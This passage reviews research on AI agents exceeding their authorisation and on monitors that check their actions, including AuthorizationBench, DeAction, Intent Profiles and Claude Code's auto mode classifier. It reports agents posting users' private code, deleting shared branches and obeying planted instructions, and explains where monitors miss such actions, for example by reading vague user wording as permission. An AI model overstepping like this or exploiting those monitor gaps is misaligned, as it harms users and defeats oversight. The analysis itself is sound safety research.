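In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep when no software prevents it. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, gives each task an "authorization contract" containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of unauthorised actions. An agent oversteps if it takes any action on the list, even if no harm follows. In one task, the user asks for the cause of a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the correct fix, but oversteps by also posting some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

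The researchers started from 44 documented cases from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned these into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. In every task, the agent is technically able to take the forbidden action, but it can also finish in a permitted way. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but does not volunteer where the limits are.

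Researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents went beyond what was authorised in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Success at the task did not indicate restraint either, since agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task.

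Zhang and colleagues read too much into the figure when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. Every task in the benchmark contains a pressure chosen because it can lead agents to overstep, and most everyday tasks probably do not. However, the benchmark counts only the actions on its list, so it misses any other overreach.

The boundary of what a user has authorised can also be unclear. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97. In one disputed run, the user wanted the AI agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, the city and the type of ticket. The person thought this went beyond the permission, while the model treated the extra details as harmless context.

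### Ordinary pressure and malicious instructions

Zhang and colleagues compared sources of pressure using 87 pairs of tasks with the same setting and stakes. One task in each pair included a planted malicious text containing either a command to take the forbidden action or a forged approval for it. The other included an ordinary pressure, such as a vague request, an outdated instruction, or a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut.

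| Model | Overstepped under malicious instructions | Overstepped under ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All | 17.6% | 23.5% |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). A plausible explanation is that developers train models to recognise planted instructions, whereas an inconvenient procedure contains nothing suspicious. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harm more than to respect limits, but their data support this only weakly. In 91 other pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action was directly harmful and in 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

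The result shows that a monitor looking only for malicious text would miss much of the overreach. It doesn't show that attackers are a smaller danger, because the benchmark used a fixed set of instructions, while an attacker can keep rewriting one until it works.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75). Asking may not be the cause, because an agent that is cautious in a given task may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also replied at once and never approved a forbidden action, whereas a busy person might approve one.

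### Judging each action against the request

A monitor can use the user's request as its reference and check every action before the agent carries it out. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built such a monitor, DeAction, for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

- It serves the user's instruction and not an instruction from elsewhere, such as a web page.
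- It has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences.
- It can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task, directly or indirectly.

The next table applies the conditions to an agent that is filling the tank with solvent.

| Action | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Opens the drain because a note from an outsider tells it to | Serving the user's instruction |
| Opens the drain to clear sediment and loses solvent | No unauthorised or unwanted consequences |
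| Changes the lighting in the next room | Contributing to the task |
| Reads the level sensor five times | None |

An action counts as aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal, even if it is exploratory, slow or unsuccessful. This suits agents that find their way around unfamiliar programs by trial and error, since a monitor that flagged every wrong menu would interrupt them constantly. The plan compliance scores, by contrast, penalise any step outside the plan.

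To test the monitor, Ning and colleagues assembled MisActBench, a set of 2,264 actions from 558 runs, with 1,264 actions labelled aligned and 1,000 misaligned. Of the misaligned actions, 562 obeyed a malicious instruction, 210 caused harm unintentionally and 228 were irrelevant. Unintended harm is rare in normal runs, so the researchers created some of the examples by inserting a plausible wrong turn into a successful run. Three people labelled each action, and their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa 0.84). People seem to find it easier to judge one action against a request than whether a whole run followed a plan, although an annotator had already removed uninformative actions such as clicks on empty space.

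DeAction first runs a quick check that approves obviously suitable actions. For the rest, a language model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences and compares them with the request. The best version had a precision of 89.9% (the share of its alarms that were real) and a recall of 76.8% (the share of unsuitable actions it caught). The better of two earlier monitors, using the same language model, had a precision of 61.3% and a recall of 73.6%.

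The monitor's precision would be much lower in everyday use, where misaligned actions are much rarer than the 44% in MisActBench. The published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 7%. If only 1 action in 100 were misaligned, the monitor's precision would be about 10%.

Recall was 90% for obeying malicious instructions, 74% for unintended harm and 68% for irrelevant actions. Overreach produced by ordinary pressure is therefore also harder to detect. One of DeAction's instructions could add to the problem by telling the model that if the user asks how to do something, doing it is not misaligned. That rule avoids needless alarms in many tasks, but it would be a poor guide for an agent that Yue had asked only for suggestions.

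When DeAction flags an action, it explains why and lets the agent propose another. In live tests it flagged 16% of steps, and in 78% of those cases the agent eventually proposed an action that DeAction accepted. The 78% figure depends on the monitor's own classifications, so it does not prove that the new actions were right. Results on 50 high-risk tasks are more informative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, attacks succeeded in 60% of the tasks without the monitor and 6% with it. On ordinary tasks the monitor still flagged about 16% of steps, but the agent's success rate fell only from 42.9% to 40.7%, and the rates for two other agents rose slightly.

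The request can also serve as a reference after an incident. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from one suspicious log entry and works backwards to the text that caused it. The program checks each logged step against the request, comparing the action, its target and any constraint on it. For the tank, opening the drain would be a wrong action, filling the neighbouring tank would be a wrong target, and filling to 0.86 m would break a constraint. In tests on attacks mixed with 9,000 harmless steps, the program in 94% of cases found the point where the malicious text had entered. It can't begin tracing until somebody has noticed a suspicious entry.

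### Judging an action against the agent's purpose

A request is a poor reference for judging an agent's actions if it is itself improper. For example, an employee might ask a company's travel-booking agent to search the payroll records, and the agent would be doing exactly what it was asked if it searched them.

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, compare an agent's behaviour with the purpose for which an organisation deployed it. Their team at Microsoft uses a language model to write an Intent Profile for each agent, based on the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's settings. If these conflict, the organisation's policies take priority, followed by the agent's role and then the developer's settings. The profile describes the agent's mission, the tasks it may perform, how it may use its tools and data, and what it must refuse.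 A monitor then reads the profile alongside each request or completed run.

The same text can be acceptable for one agent and not for another. For example, a security agent can legitimately analyse a malicious instruction as evidence, but a travel-booking agent has no reason to act on it.

Copty and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,536 simulated runs of four agents that handled office work, travel, banking and messaging. Attackers had planted instructions in 10,439 of the runs, and the monitor had to identify the 2,480 in which the attack succeeded. The main measure was again the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), here the chance that a run with a successful attack gets a higher suspicion score than a run without one.

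| What the monitor read besides the run | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent's purpose | 0.843 |
| The agent's settings, unprocessed | 0.897 |
| The user's request as the standard (AlignmentCheck) | 0.909 |
| The Intent Profile | 0.949 |

The monitor with the profile ranked about 5% of such pairs wrongly, compared with 9% for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that the researchers adapted to give scores. Most of the gain over the unprocessed settings must come from how the profile organises the information, although the profile also states rules about which sources to trust.

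AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. At a threshold of 0.5, AlignmentCheck was better by most measures. It caught 91.2% of the attacks with 95.9% precision, while the monitor with the profile caught 93.3% with 75.9% precision. These figures imply false alarm rates of about 1% for AlignmentCheck and 9% for the other monitor. For AlignmentCheck to have a lower AUROC despite these results, the attacks it missed must have scored below roughly nine in ten of the other runs, so a threshold low enough to catch them would have flagged almost every run.

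Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in normal work. It also covered only planted instructions, although the profile should be particularly good at handling improper requests. The evidence for those comes from 887 artificial examples. The F1 score for recognising harmless requests outside an agent's purpose rose from 8% with the unprocessed settings to 76% with the profile.

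Checking actions only against the agent's purpose would not have protected Yue's inbox, because deleting emails is a normal function of an email assistant. The next table shows how the verdicts differ for the tank agent, whose purpose is to operate the valves and the pump.

| Event | Agent's own plan | User's request | Deployed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plans a flush and opens the drain without asking | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
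| The user asks the agent to order a new pump, and it does | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| The agent reads the level sensor five times | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

### Auto mode and what its classifier sees

Anthropic put a monitor of this kind into everyday use with auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code. Until then, users typically had to approve each command unless they isolated the agent from the rest of the computer or turned off approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of the requests and paid less attention to them over time. The company had also recorded its agents overstepping while trying to help. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches", deleted copies of the code on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

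In auto mode, actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review them through version control. A second language model, acting as a classifier, checks all other actions before they run, including system commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it re-examines the same material, reasoning step by step before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

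| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate, 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, which fits the earlier finding that agents' reports can be misleading. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the contents of web pages, because attackers plant instructions there. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

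If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell without the results whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Even so, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at recognising overreach in Anthropic's tests. By contrast, Ning and colleagues found that their monitor did worst when it was given the previous actions without any description of the screen. The findings probably differ because the actions do. A command to delete a folder names the folder, whereas a mouse click at a certain position can't be interpreted without the screen.

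The check also covers work that one agent passes to another. The first agent's instructions appear where the second would normally see a user's message, so anything in them looks authorised. The classifier therefore examines the instructions at handover, when it can still compare them with the user's request.

### Why the classifier misses dangerous actions

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Such overreach may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

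In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history to do so. The request is related to the action but does not clearly permit it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once, and the classifier treated this as approval for the next. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

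These errors differ from those of a detector that misses an unusual reading. If the tank's operator says "sort out the level", a monitor may calculate exactly how much solvent will leave through the drain but be unable to determine whether the operator meant that. A more specific request, rather than more accurate sensors, would settle the question.

### Comparison with human reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment, where the agent asked for permission as usual. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured.

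| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If a reviewer and auto mode both had to approve each command, 110 dangerous commands would still have passed, compared with 116 under auto mode alone, so adding the reviewers would have stopped only six more. The reviewers also became less careful over a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change. Lack of practice may contribute. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, people who had never experienced a particular failure rated it as harder to notice than people who had.

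The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic had earlier acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment is consistent with this but suggests that such people are rare.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those in auto mode, as involving serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

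Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Together with the experiment, these figures suggest that people engage with plans but approve most single actions with little scrutiny. The figures do not measure how well people detect danger, because users may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about a feature, and most single actions are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would reject few of them.

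Users see a plan once, before the work begins, and it describes the work in terms of what they want. Requests to approve single actions come by the dozen or the hundred, often in the middle of other work. Approval therefore seems to work best for deciding what an agent should do, with software checking the individual steps. A plan that names its risky steps could also help the software by replacing vague permission with specific permission. Approval of plans is no guarantee either, since Felder and colleagues found that some people accept plans they do not fully understand.

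### Tests by outside companies

Two outside companies tested auto mode, though Anthropic engaged both and published the results itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic had not simply fitted the classifier to known examples. Because Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, the 7% does not replace the 17% estimate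 for ordinary overreach.

The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether agents resisted planted instructions in 72 scenarios, repeating each ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 5.8% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with a similar automatic reviewer and 19% succeeded with no restrictions.

The comparison shows that a reviewer can prevent most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against Codex. It shows much less about auto mode, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models even without auto mode. The 720 attempts also provide less information than 720 independent attempts would, because they include ten repeats of each scenario. If all 720 were independent, the true success rate could be at most about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. If the ten repeats of a scenario always gave the same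 result, it could be as high as 4%. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every type of subscription, while automated runs with no person present still started with manual approval.

### When most alarms are false

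As with the tank's alarms, most of auto mode's alarms are false if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, which is an assumption and not a measurement. With the published error rates, the share of alarms that are real is

(0.0001 × 0.83) / (0.0001 × 0.83 + 0.9999 × 0.004) ≈ 2%.

The next table gives the numbers per million actions for this and other assumptions.

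| Dangerous actions | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

At 1 in 10,000, a person handling every alarm would see about 48 false alarms for each real one, and would probably soon approve them without reading them, as the testers did.

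Auto mode avoids this by letting the agent try again before calling a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. A false alarm then usually leads to just one more attempt. The software calls the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the run if no user is present.

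As a rough estimate, a session with 500 checked actions would have two false alarms on average. If one in ten of the new attempts after a false alarm is also blocked, three blocks in a row would occur by mistake in about one session in 50. Calling the user only after three blocks in a row, rather than after every block, would therefore reduce needless calls from 4,000 to 40 per million actions.

Retrying also gives an agent more chances to do damage. If an agent kept proposing equally dangerous actions and the classifier independently missed 17% of them, 43 out of 100 agents would get one through before the third block. The software would call a user about the other 57, so most of its calls would be justified. The real figures depend on how agents respond to being blocked. An agent that accepts the reason and changes course causes no further danger, but if it tries to get around the block,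 a limit of three attempts is too generous for irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.
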